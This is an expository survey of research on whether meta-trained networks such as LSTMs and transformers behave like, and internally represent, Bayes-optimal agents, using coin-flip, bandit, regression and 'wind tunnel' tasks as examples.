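# Do meta-learned agents hold Bayesian beliefs? Matching behavior and matching internal states

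## What are a meta-learned agent and a Bayes-optimal agent?

A meta-learned agent is a system trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind from a few observations. A Bayes-optimal agent, a concept from statistics and decision theory, starts with a probability for every situation it might be in, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and then predicts or acts so as to score best on average. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a meta-learned network, but on simple tasks its outputs are often nearly identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agent. It is much less clear whether the network has beliefs in the sense that the Bayesian agent does.

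### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with some probability θ, its bias. Before each of 20 flips, an agent gives a probability of heads, and after each flip it sees the outcome, but it is never told θ. A new coin with a new bias is then used for the next 20 flips. Each run of 20 flips is an *episode*, and θ is the hidden parameter that differs between tasks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used this game as one of fourteen tasks to compare trained networks with their ideal counterparts.

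The bias θ is drawn from a fixed distribution, the *task distribution*. In the simplest version, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is the Beta(1,1) distribution; the density of Beta(α, β) at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). The ideal agent uses the task distribution as its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible biases before any flip.

After a flip, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of θ by the probability which that value gave to the outcome, and then rescales so that the total is 1. Heads multiplies the weight by θ and tails by 1−θ. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over the hidden parameter given the observations so far. With a Beta prior the whole calculation shrinks to adding one: heads raises α by one, tails raises β by one. To predict, the agent averages over the posterior, which gives heads a probability of α/(α+β).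 This averaged distribution over the next observation is the *posterior predictive*. Here is the agent's progress through heads, tails, heads:

| Flips so far | Posterior | Density | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1,1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| heads | Beta(2,1) | 2θ | 2/3 |
| heads, tails | Beta(2,2) | 6θ(1−θ) | 1/2 |
| heads, tails, heads | Beta(3,2) | 12θ²(1−θ) | 3/5 |

The final prediction is 3/5 rather than the observed frequency of 2/3 because a uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. After h heads in n flips, the agent predicts heads with probability (h+1)/(n+2), a formula Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Mikulik and colleagues also ran the game with a different prior, Beta(1,5), under which most coins favor tails. The same three flips then lead to Beta(3,6) and a predicted chance of heads of 1/3.

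A Bayes-optimal agent is the one with the best *expected* score under a given task distribution, given what it has observed. The score in this game is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, summed over the flips. On a coin with a bias of 0.2, an agent that always answered 0.2 would beat the Bayes-optimal agent, but it would do much worse on most other coins. For log loss, predicting with the posterior predictive gives the best expected score. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975.

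The order of the flips doesn't matter, so tails, heads, heads would also have ended at Beta(3,2). The agent can therefore keep only the counts of heads and tails. A summary of the history is a *sufficient statistic* if it keeps everything needed for predicting or acting, and it is minimal if it keeps nothing else. The full list of flips is also sufficient, but it is far from minimal. Twenty flips have 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible pairs of counts.

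The current prediction, however, is not sufficient. In the table, the prediction is 1/2 both before any flip and after one head and one tail. One more head moves it to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second, because a new flip counts for less when others have already been observed. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) makes the general point that different posteriors can produce identical predictions, so matching predictions don't establish which posterior, if any, produced them.

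### Adding a choice of action

Unlike in the coin game, the agent's choices in a *two-armed bandit* affect what it observes next. The bandit is named after slot machines and has two levers, or arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own hidden probability and otherwise pays 0. The agent pulls one arm per turn and tries to collect as much as possible over the episode. If both hidden probabilities come from Beta(1,1), the coin arithmetic applies to each arm separately, and the sufficient statistic is four counts, the successes and failures of each arm. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the posterior in this role a *belief state*. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the distribution over the hidden state of the environment given the whole history of actions and observations. This technical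 usage leaves open whether the agent has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

The agent must now also decide how to use the posterior. Pulling the arm that looks better now is exploitation, and pulling the other one to find out more is exploration. Suppose arm A has paid out 10 times in 19 pulls, and the agent has never tried arm B. The predicted payoffs are 11/21 for A and 1/2 for B. The agent should pull A if it has one pull left, but B if it has two. There is a 1/2 chance that B pays out, in which case its predicted payoff rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. Otherwise, the agent goes back to A. The expected total is 23/21, against 22/21 for starting with A. B is the better first pull, despite its lower predicted payoff, because a good result would change which arm the agent pulls next.

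In general, the value of pulling arm a is

Q(a | counts) = Σ_r p(r | counts of arm a) × [ r + γ × max_a′ Q(a′ | updated counts) ],

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q is zero once the episode has ended. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the arm with the highest Q. There is no separate bonus for curiosity in the formula. Exploration pays, when it does, through the pulls that are still to come. And sometimes it doesn't pay at all: *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) treats a bandit in which one arm's payoff is certain, and depending on the length of the agent's life and the size of its uncertainty, the optimal strategy is either to investigate the other arm or to take the certain one from the start. Networks trained on such bandits fell into the same two regimes. An optimal agent, in other words, need not look as if it is learning anything.

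Expanding the recursion branch by branch quickly becomes impractical. For their bandits, Mikulik and colleagues instead used the Gittins index, a score computed for each arm from that arm's counts alone. The agent then pulls the arm with the higher score. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that this rule is optimal for an endless run with discounted rewards, but that an agent can beat it in short episodes by exploiting sooner. Strictly speaking, then, the rule only approximates the ideal agent for episodes of 20 pulls.

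### How meta-training works

A meta-learned agent reaches its strategy by another road. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training loop for a predictor in four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting value.
2. Sample a task from the task distribution, for instance a coin with a random bias.
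3. Generate one or more sequences of data from that task.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly so as to reduce its log loss on those sequences.

Then the loop starts again with a new task. In their coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues repeated the adjustment 1,000 times, each time on 256 sequences of 100 flips. Afterwards the experimenter freezes the weights, and the network uses those same weights for any new coin. The network sees only the flips and is never given the bias, the prior or Bayes' rule. Because the coin changes between episodes, no single fixed answer will do well.

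For bandits, the training signal is reward. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit, each 100 pulls long. On every turn, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the turn number as input. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes, where it still adapted to each new pair of arms. When they removed only the reward from the input, performance dropped to chance. Since the weights were fixed during testing, this is good evidence that the network adapted within each episode because the rewards it received changed its internal activity.

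Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) explain in *RL²* that the weights, which change slowly during training, encode a learning algorithm, and the activations hold that algorithm's state on the current task. Nobody has to program the algorithm's exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that when the training objective is total reward over a long stretch of play on one task, it already favors finding out about the task early.

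### Where the memory is

The early studies used recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers. In the networks of Mikulik and colleagues, that list had 64 entries for the coin task and 512 for the bandit task, while the ideal agents need only two and four. The network therefore has plenty of room to retain information the task doesn't require, or to arrange the required information in a way that isn't obvious.

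Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, keep their memory differently. For each item, or token, in the input, every layer computes a pair of vectors, a key and a value, and later tokens draw on all the earlier pairs through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can still be written as a recurrent network with the stored keys and values as its state, but this state gains a row with every token. *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026) describes a choice between transformers, whose growing memory slows each successive token, and linear recurrent networks, which take a fixed time per token but have limited recall.

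*In-context learning* is when a transformer adapts to a task using the contents of its input, with its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues observed the same kind of adaptation in their bandit network, and Genewein and colleagues trained both an LSTM and a transformer on the same random coins. In-context learning also has practical uses. For example, the transformer TabPFN makes predictions from small tables of data, handling each new table purely in context. Aswadi and colleagues count it as the same kind of meta-trained system as their coin predictor.

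Large language models are a harder case because nobody can write down their task distribution. Genewein and colleagues regard them as implicitly meta-trained, since their training text comes from a huge variety of sources and each document is a little like an episode. But they warn that limited data, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs may keep such models from the Bayesian ideal. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that where the true posterior is unknown, as it is for natural language, researchers cannot separate real Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorized templates. In coin and bandit tasks, by contrast, the correct posterior is available at every step.

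### Both agents as state machines

Once the weights are frozen, the ideal agent and the trained network turn out to be objects of the same type. Each is a *state machine*: it has an internal state, a rule that updates the state on each input, and a rule that produces an output. Mikulik and colleagues write the two rules as functions of the current input x and the previous state s:

new state = g(x, s), output = f(x, s).

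For the coin game the parts look like this:

| | State | Update rule | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | heads h and tails t | add one to h or to t | (h+1)/(h+t+2) |
| Recurrent network | a fixed-length list of numbers | a function that training has shaped | a readout that training has shaped |
| Transformer | keys and values for every flip so far | append a row in each layer | attention over the rows, then a readout |

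In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) draw the ideal coin predictor as a lattice with one node for each pair of heads and tails counts. Each node has one outgoing arrow for heads and one for tails. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same node because they give the same counts. They also observe that the training objective doesn't force a network to merge these two paths. A network can score just as well if the paths lead to different states, as long as both states produce the right outputs from then on.

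So "the network does what the Bayesian agent does" could mean more than one thing, and three programs for the coin game show how much the meanings can differ. The first keeps the counts of heads and tails. The second keeps only its current prediction p and the number of flips so far, n. After each new flip, it adds (x − p)/(n + 3) to p, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third keeps the entire list of flips and looks up its answer in an enormous table. All three answer 3/5 after heads, tails, heads, and they agree on every other sequence too.

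The programs differ internally. The counts can be translated into p and n and back without loss, so the counting program and the correcting program always pass through corresponding states, though their arithmetic differs. The table program's states can be translated into counts but not back, because different lists of flips can give the same counts. A consistent translation of this kind is called a *simulation*. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their recurrent networks resemble the table program, with separate states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads where the Bayesian agent has one.

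Someone who claims that a trained network believes the coin probably favors heads might base this on the network giving the same answers as the Bayesian agent, having states that correspond to that agent's, or running the same procedure. Which of these, if any, would make the claim true?

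## Why does training on many tasks produce Bayesian behavior, and how close does it come?

In the coin game, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes-optimal one, even though the training loop never applies Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues derive this in a few lines of algebra. Their result is about the predictor's outputs, and it depends on conditions that trained networks meet to very different degrees.

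### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Suppose there are only two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and each episode uses one or the other with equal chance. Let θ be the coin, τ a whole sequence of flips, and π(τ) the probability that the network gives to that sequence, which is the product of its flip-by-flip predictions. The expected log loss is

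L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) × [−log π(τ)].

The network never sees θ, so the term in brackets depends only on the flips. This means that the sum over coins can come first:

L(π) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ).

P(τ) is the *mixture* over tasks, the chance of seeing τ when the coin is unknown. The new expression is a cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

L(π) = H(P) + KL(P‖π).

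H(P) is the entropy of the mixture and does not depend on π. KL(P‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra loss from predicting with π when the data follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π and P are identical. So the mixture is the unique minimizer of the loss.

Averaging the two coins may sound like a recipe for predicting 1/2 forever. It isn't, because the average is over whole sequences. Two heads in a row have probability ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.34, and a first head has probability 0.5. After one head, the mixture therefore gives 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 to another. Bayes' rule leads to the same number: one head moves the weights on the two coins to 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. In general,

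π*(next flip | past) = P(past and next flip) / P(past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(next flip | θ, past),

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive.

Counting training episodes gives the same result without algebra. Among all episodes that open with heads, four in five use the 0.8 coin, so 68% of them have heads on the second flip. A network that fits this frequency gives the Bayesian answer, however it computes it. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, since drawing a task and then drawing data from it produces the right conditional frequencies.

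Whichever coin is used, the mixture gives any sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. Its total log loss is therefore at most one bit more than that of someone who knows the coin, however long the episode.

### What has to hold

The network must be able to represent the optimal predictor. A memory with ten distinct states, for example, cannot separate the 21 pairs of head and tail counts possible after 20 coin flips. Training must also find that predictor, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption" in their own analysis. Kuo and colleagues report a bandit task on which standard meta-reinforcement learning fails. If the network trained on only a few tasks, the optimal predictor is the mixture over those few.

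The loss weights each history by how often the task distribution produces it, so histories that never occur have no weight. If a network's predictions at some position are on average 0.001 bits worse than the optimum, they could still be a full bit worse on a history that occurs in one episode in a thousand. A tiny average gap is therefore strong evidence of near-optimal predictions on typical histories, but not on rare ones.

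### Reward fixes less than log loss

Bandits have no such unique target. Ortega and colleagues define an optimal policy as any policy that maximizes expected total reward, and there can be many. If both arms have the same prior, an agent that always starts with the left arm gets as much reward on average as one that always starts with the right, but the two then see different data. The agent that starts left never encounters a history that begins with a right pull, so what it would do after one doesn't affect its score.

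Even when only one action is optimal, an experimenter can infer little from it about the agent's predicted payoffs. On the last pull, an optimal agent chooses arm A whether it predicts 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B, or 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The optimal action values are unique, so a network that learns to output them has a definite target. But an experimenter who sees only an agent's pulls can compare much less with the Bayesian ideal than one who sees a predicted probability for every coin flip.

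Log loss on actions would again give training a unique Bayesian target, but that target is not the policy that maximizes expected reward. If an expert who knows the task supplies the right action during training, the network learns to choose each action with the posterior probability that the expert would choose it. This is Thompson sampling, a standard exploration strategy.

### What follows about memory

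Ortega and colleagues also claim that the network's memory tracks sufficient statistics of the past. Part of this claim follows from the result about outputs. If two histories lead a recurrent network to the same internal state, it must give the same predictions for the same inputs from then on. If all those predictions are optimal, the same predictions must be optimal for both histories, so the state has lost no information that matters for prediction.

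That conclusion leaves open how the state encodes the counts. The state also need not be minimal, since the objective doesn't force the network to merge equivalent histories. Ortega and colleagues add that trained networks often keep these histories apart, and that different random seeds can produce different machines. They also plot the memory of a small LSTM, trained on episodes of ten flips, in two dimensions, and the picture looks much like the lattice of counts. But paths that seem to meet in a two-dimensional projection may be far apart in the full state. Sufficiency is close to trivial for a transformer, because it stores something for every past token.

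### From coins to language models

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to text. In its model, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that emit the visible words. Predicting such documents well requires inferring the concept. A prompt like "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" jumps between people in a way no biography would, but its examples share a concept. The paper proves that with enough examples the most probable completion becomes the correct one, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure.

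Their proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so it is a theorem about that distribution, and only experiments can show whether a trained network achieves that fit. They trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents with five concepts, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Accuracy stayed flat when the networks were trained on a single concept, and the networks failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set.

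The training loss hardly constrains what a model does on inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, such as prompts with 64 examples. On the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM had nearly the same validation loss, 1.33 and 1.35, but on these prompts the transformer was right 85% of the time and the LSTM 96%. Reordering four examples could also change a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Order matters somewhat for the ideal predictor here too, because the documents are chains, so accuracy alone cannot show how much of this effect is a departure from Bayesian behavior.

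*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) used the same fact about log loss to build a statistical tool. The user chooses a prior that is easy to sample from, generates many artificial datasets from it and trains a transformer to predict held-out values. The resulting *prior-data fitted network* approximates the posterior predictive for a new dataset. It does so orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, two common priors over functions. TabPFN belongs to this line of work.

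Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained a transformer to sample from the posterior over a statistical model's hidden quantities, such as its parameters, instead of only predicting data. Its samples are similar in quality to those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard slow method. This transformer outputs a posterior because it was designed to. A network that only predicts data may or may not represent one internally.

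### The Bayes gap

How far is a trained network from the ideal? Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use an old identity for squared error to separate the network's own failings from unavoidable uncertainty:

expected error = (prediction − posterior mean)² + posterior variance.

They call the average of the first term the *Bayes gap*. In the coin game with a uniform prior, heads, tails, heads leads to Beta(3,2), with mean 0.6 and variance 0.04. A network that estimates the bias at 0.65 has an expected squared error of 0.0425. Any predictor would have at least the 0.04 from the variance, and the other 0.0025 is the network's gap. More training can shrink the gap but not the variance, which only more flips can reduce. For log loss, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) defines the gap as the excess loss over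 the posterior predictive, which by the calculation above is an expected KL divergence.

Wakayama and Suzuki also bound the gap. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, it is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where N is the number of training prompts, p their length, m the number of features the network computes, d the dimension of one example together with its label, and α a measure of how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the data. More features allow a finer approximation but take more data to learn. The title of the paper is stronger than this theorem, which covers a simplified transformer that averages its features over all examples with equal weight, and which takes for granted that training finds the best fit to its data.

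In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, a GPT-2-style network learned a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks for which the exact Bayesian answer is available. The gap fell as N and p grew. A curve that used both explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone. They take this as support for the bound's general form but not its exact exponents, which seems right.

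### Wind tunnels

Mikulik and colleagues had already found near-optimal scores for their recurrent agents in 2020. The most detailed measurements for transformers come from Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They use what they call Bayesian wind tunnels: artificial tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible cases for a network to memorize. There are four:

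- **Bijections.** A hidden one-to-one mapping pairs 20 symbols with 20 outputs. The network sees some pairs and predicts the output for the next symbol.
- **Hidden Markov models.** A header gives the probabilities of a fresh HMM with five states and five symbols. The network must keep track of the unseen state as symbols arrive, so what it infers is the current state and not the HMM's parameters.
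- **Regression.** The network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights and predicts a seventh.
- **Associative recall.** The network reads 16 cue–target pairs and must then produce the target for a given cue.

The experiments compared small transformers of about 2.7 million parameters with LSTMs, Mamba (a recurrent design whose updates depend on the input) and plain feedforward networks (MLPs). For bijections and hidden Markov models (HMMs), the main score is the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian prediction.

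| | Bijections (bits of error) | HMMs (bits of error) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

So the same objective does not make every network Bayesian. The LSTM does very well on the bijection task but no better than the MLP on the HMM task. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra attribute this to the architecture, arguing that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but fail when they must track a changing state or look up an item by its content. They limit this conclusion to their own training procedure. The limit is justified, because a transformer they tuned for the HMM task, with nearly the same number of parameters, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the one in the table.

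Different distributions can have the same entropy, so the study also reports KL divergences from the exact answer, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They are 0.00082 for new symbols in the bijection task, below 0.000001 for repeated symbols, which the task description rules out, and 0.00011 for HMMs. Regression is less exact, at 0.034, compared with 0.22 for the MLP. These are very close matches, and especially for the bijections and HMMs, they are very strong evidence of Bayesian behavior on inputs from the training distribution.

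The HMM result is ambiguous, however, because one part of the paper describes the network's target as the next symbol and another describes it as the current hidden state. If the target was the hidden state, the network outputs a posterior by design, much like Reuter and colleagues' network.

The tuned HMM transformer was trained on sequences of 20 symbols. On longer sequences its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 at 50, with no jump at the training length. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra interpret this as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The result is evidence against a computation that stops at step 20, but the error at 50 symbols is almost 400 times the error at 20, so the computation probably doesn't continue unchanged. A variant without attention in its top two layers would also have passed as Bayesian at the training length,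 where its error was only 0.0016 bits, but its error rose to 1.79 bits at 50 symbols.

### What the internal geometry adds

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra also describe three stages in the model's internal computation. In the first layer, the key vectors for different symbols point in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average overlap of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. They interpret these directions as a frame for the hypotheses. One attention head in that layer matters far more than any other, and removing it badly damages the predictions. In later layers, attention concentrates on the options that are still possible. Late in training, the attention outputs spread along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior.

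Removing any single layer raises the error more than tenfold, so the structure clearly matters to the computation. The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the bijection task the entropy for a new symbol depends only on how many pairs have appeared. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position, and a network that only counted pairs could produce one. The HMM task is a better test because its entropy depends on the particular symbols. Mamba's final-layer states in that task fall into five clusters according to which hidden state is most likely, but a linear readout recovers only 40% of the variance in entropy. None of these measurements tests whether the network represents the full posterior or updates it by Bayes' rule.

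The study's claim of Bayesian inference is limited to "the input-output function the transformer computes". The theorem of Ortega and colleagues has the same scope.

### Inference, or crossing off used answers?

The bijection task has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings, but the exact answer for a new symbol is that every unused output is equally likely. A program can give this answer by tracking which outputs have appeared and spreading its probability evenly over the rest, without using hypotheses about mappings or even storing which symbol went with which output. For example, the posterior after "1 goes to A, 2 goes to B" has no mapping in common with the posterior after "1 goes to B, 2 goes to A", yet both give the same prediction for symbol 3.

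Crossing off used outputs is the Bayesian solution to this prediction problem, just as adding one to a count is for the coin. But performance on this task doesn't show whether a network represents the posterior over mappings or keeps a list of used outputs. If symbols repeated, the network would have to remember the pairs, but a lookup is enough for that.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, built tasks for which crossing off is not enough. Half of their sequences come from arbitrary bijections on 16 symbols and half from pairings, in which x going to y means that y goes back to x and no symbol goes to itself. Suppose the network has seen 3 go to 7 and must predict where 7 goes. The crossing-off rule gives 3 a probability of 1/15. A Bayesian predictor must also weigh the two classes. The observation had probability 1/15 under pairings and 1/16 under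 bijections, so the posterior probability of a pairing is 16/31. Under a pairing, 7 must go to 3, so the total probability of 3 is 16/31 + 15/31 × 1/15 = 17/31, or about 0.55.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.011 bits of the exact entropy on this task, and within 0.009 bits when the symbols changed their meaning in every sequence. That accuracy rules out crossing off alone, but not every other shortcut, since a network could check for returned pairs and apply a learned weight to each. Dalal and colleagues also report errors in the network's "class posterior", but they calculate it from the output probabilities, so it isn't separate evidence about the network's internal states.

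Trained networks can also fall well short of Bayesian prediction. In another task, the special class consists of rotations, which add the same number to every symbol and wrap around at 16. The error was 0.12 bits with ordinary number tokens and 0.009 bits with arbitrary labels that always kept the same meaning. When the labels changed in every sequence and a header explained them, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and enlarging the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced it only to 1.17. A Bayes-optimal predictor would lose nothing from this relabeling. A separate network learned to decode the header perfectly, but another that had to decode it and then add reached 18.6% accuracy. The shortfall probably comes from training, which taught the networks the separate steps but not how to combine them.

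### Predicting behavior from the prior

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) used the Bayes-optimal predictor for a more demanding purpose, to try to predict how a transformer would respond to new tests. Most of their sequences come from Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. The rules for what follows different tokens are related, so evidence from one context helps in others.

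In the first experiment, one transformer learned to predict flips of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another learned on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 256 flips of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between Bayes-optimal predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits.

Tasks with hidden structure were harder. In one family, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of independent parts, and the code that assigns labels to pairs changes with every sequence. Feder and Urbanke measured the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that knows all the parameters. After 1,024 tokens, it was 0.038 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 0.040 for eight-layer transformers. Two runs of two-layer transformers, which also had less training, gave 0.134 and 0.143 bits, close to the 0.124 bits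 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure. A model that is close to Bayesian is close under a particular prior, which may not be the one behind the data.

Four further tests kept the weights fixed. Two of them used data that break the training assumptions:

- **Scrambled labels.** Transformers had learned a fixed code for pairs, and the test scrambled it. The Bayes-optimal predictor keeps assuming two independent parts, so it goes on paying for the mistake however much data it sees. Theory put that lasting cost at 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309.
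- **A change of rules.** Partway through a sequence, one or both parts switched to new transition probabilities. Two changes should cost twice as much as one, or 0.345 bits, and the measured cost was 0.350.

The other two stayed within the training family:

- **A token's first appearance.** Nothing has yet shown what follows this token, but other contexts can help if all of them share a preference for certain tokens. In the hardest setting, the transformer was 0.012 bits behind the Bayes-optimal predictor, and a predictor that used only token counts was 0.211 behind.
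- **Copying.** When a token returns, repeating whatever followed it last time sometimes pays. The value of using token order in this way was 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 for the transformer in one representative setting.

This is better evidence than a matching learning curve, because a network could match the curve and still fail any of these tests. The doubling is weaker evidence than the other results, though, because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two parts separately and symmetrically will show it, whether or not it is Bayesian. They worked with at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters, and they write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". A network could get the same results by using attention to gather the relevant counts and a learned formula to turn them into a forecast, without representing a distribution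 over the hidden parameters.

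## Does the match survive outside the training distribution?

The loss hardly constrains a network on sequences that training rarely or never produced, so those sequences are the best place to distinguish a network that computes a posterior from one that only turns counts into forecasts. In the wind-tunnel study, the transformer's error grew on sequences longer than those in training. A new task departs further from the training distribution, and even the ideal answer becomes ambiguous because it depends on which tasks count as possible.

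### Two Bayesian predictors for the same training data

Suppose an experimenter draws two coin biases from the uniform distribution, gets 0.2 and 0.8, and trains a network on only those two coins. The experimenter can then compare the network with two ideal predictors, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the memorizing and the generalizing predictor.

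The *memorizing predictor* uses the finite set of training tasks as its prior. Here it gives each of the two coins a probability of 1/2 and rules out every other bias. After h heads and t tails, its odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are 4^(h−t) to 1. The *generalizing predictor*'s prior is the wider distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks, which here is Beta(1,1), so it predicts heads with probability (h+1)/(h+t+2).

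| Flips so far | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads, 4 tails | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 heads, 9 tails | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The two predictors nearly agree after 16 heads in 20 flips, which is typical of the 0.8 coin. They differ widely after 11 heads in 20, which occurs in about one training episode in 250. A useful test input has to be one on which the predictors disagree, and a rare input may not be. Ten heads and ten tails is even rarer than 11 heads, but both predictors give heads a probability of 1/2.

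On the two training coins, the memorizing predictor beats the generalizing predictor by only about 2.3 bits in total over 256 flips. On a fair coin, its prediction swings between 0.2 and 0.8 and never settles at 1/2. Over 256 flips of the fair coin, it loses about 70 bits on average compared with someone who knows the coin is fair, while the generalizing predictor loses about 3.

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly. The memorizing one is optimal for an agent that will only ever meet those two coins, and by Ortega and colleagues' argument it is also the only predictor that minimizes expected log loss in training.

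### A threshold in the number of tasks

Trained networks don't always reach that target. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight weights. The network reads up to 16 examples, each made of a vector x of eight random inputs and an output y = w·x + noise, and predicts each y from the examples before it. They drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero and trained the network on endless fresh examples from those M vectors. The loss was squared error, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean.

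The memorizing predictor estimates w as an average of the training vectors, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit with a pull toward zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs so far and y the outputs. With a single weight, training values of 1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25, one example at x = 1, y = 0.5 leads the memorizing predictor to an estimate of 0.96 and ridge regression to 0.40.

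With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor, which also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks, M, grows. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of data per task while keeping the set of tasks fixed. This favored memorizing only up to a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), although one would expect it to do so at every M. Above the threshold, more data on the same tasks brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

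For any finite M, the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. A network above the threshold therefore fails to minimize its training objective, and it can solve new tasks because of that failure. "Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to this failure. The network's predictions still match those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the Gaussian, which includes tasks that never occurred in training.

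Perhaps training stops short of the optimum because the network stores all the tasks, but only imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training vector in the memorizing predictor's prior with a Gaussian, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. They also built new tasks partway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better than the memorizing predictor on the tasks in the middle, and with 2^15 it did as well as ridge regression.

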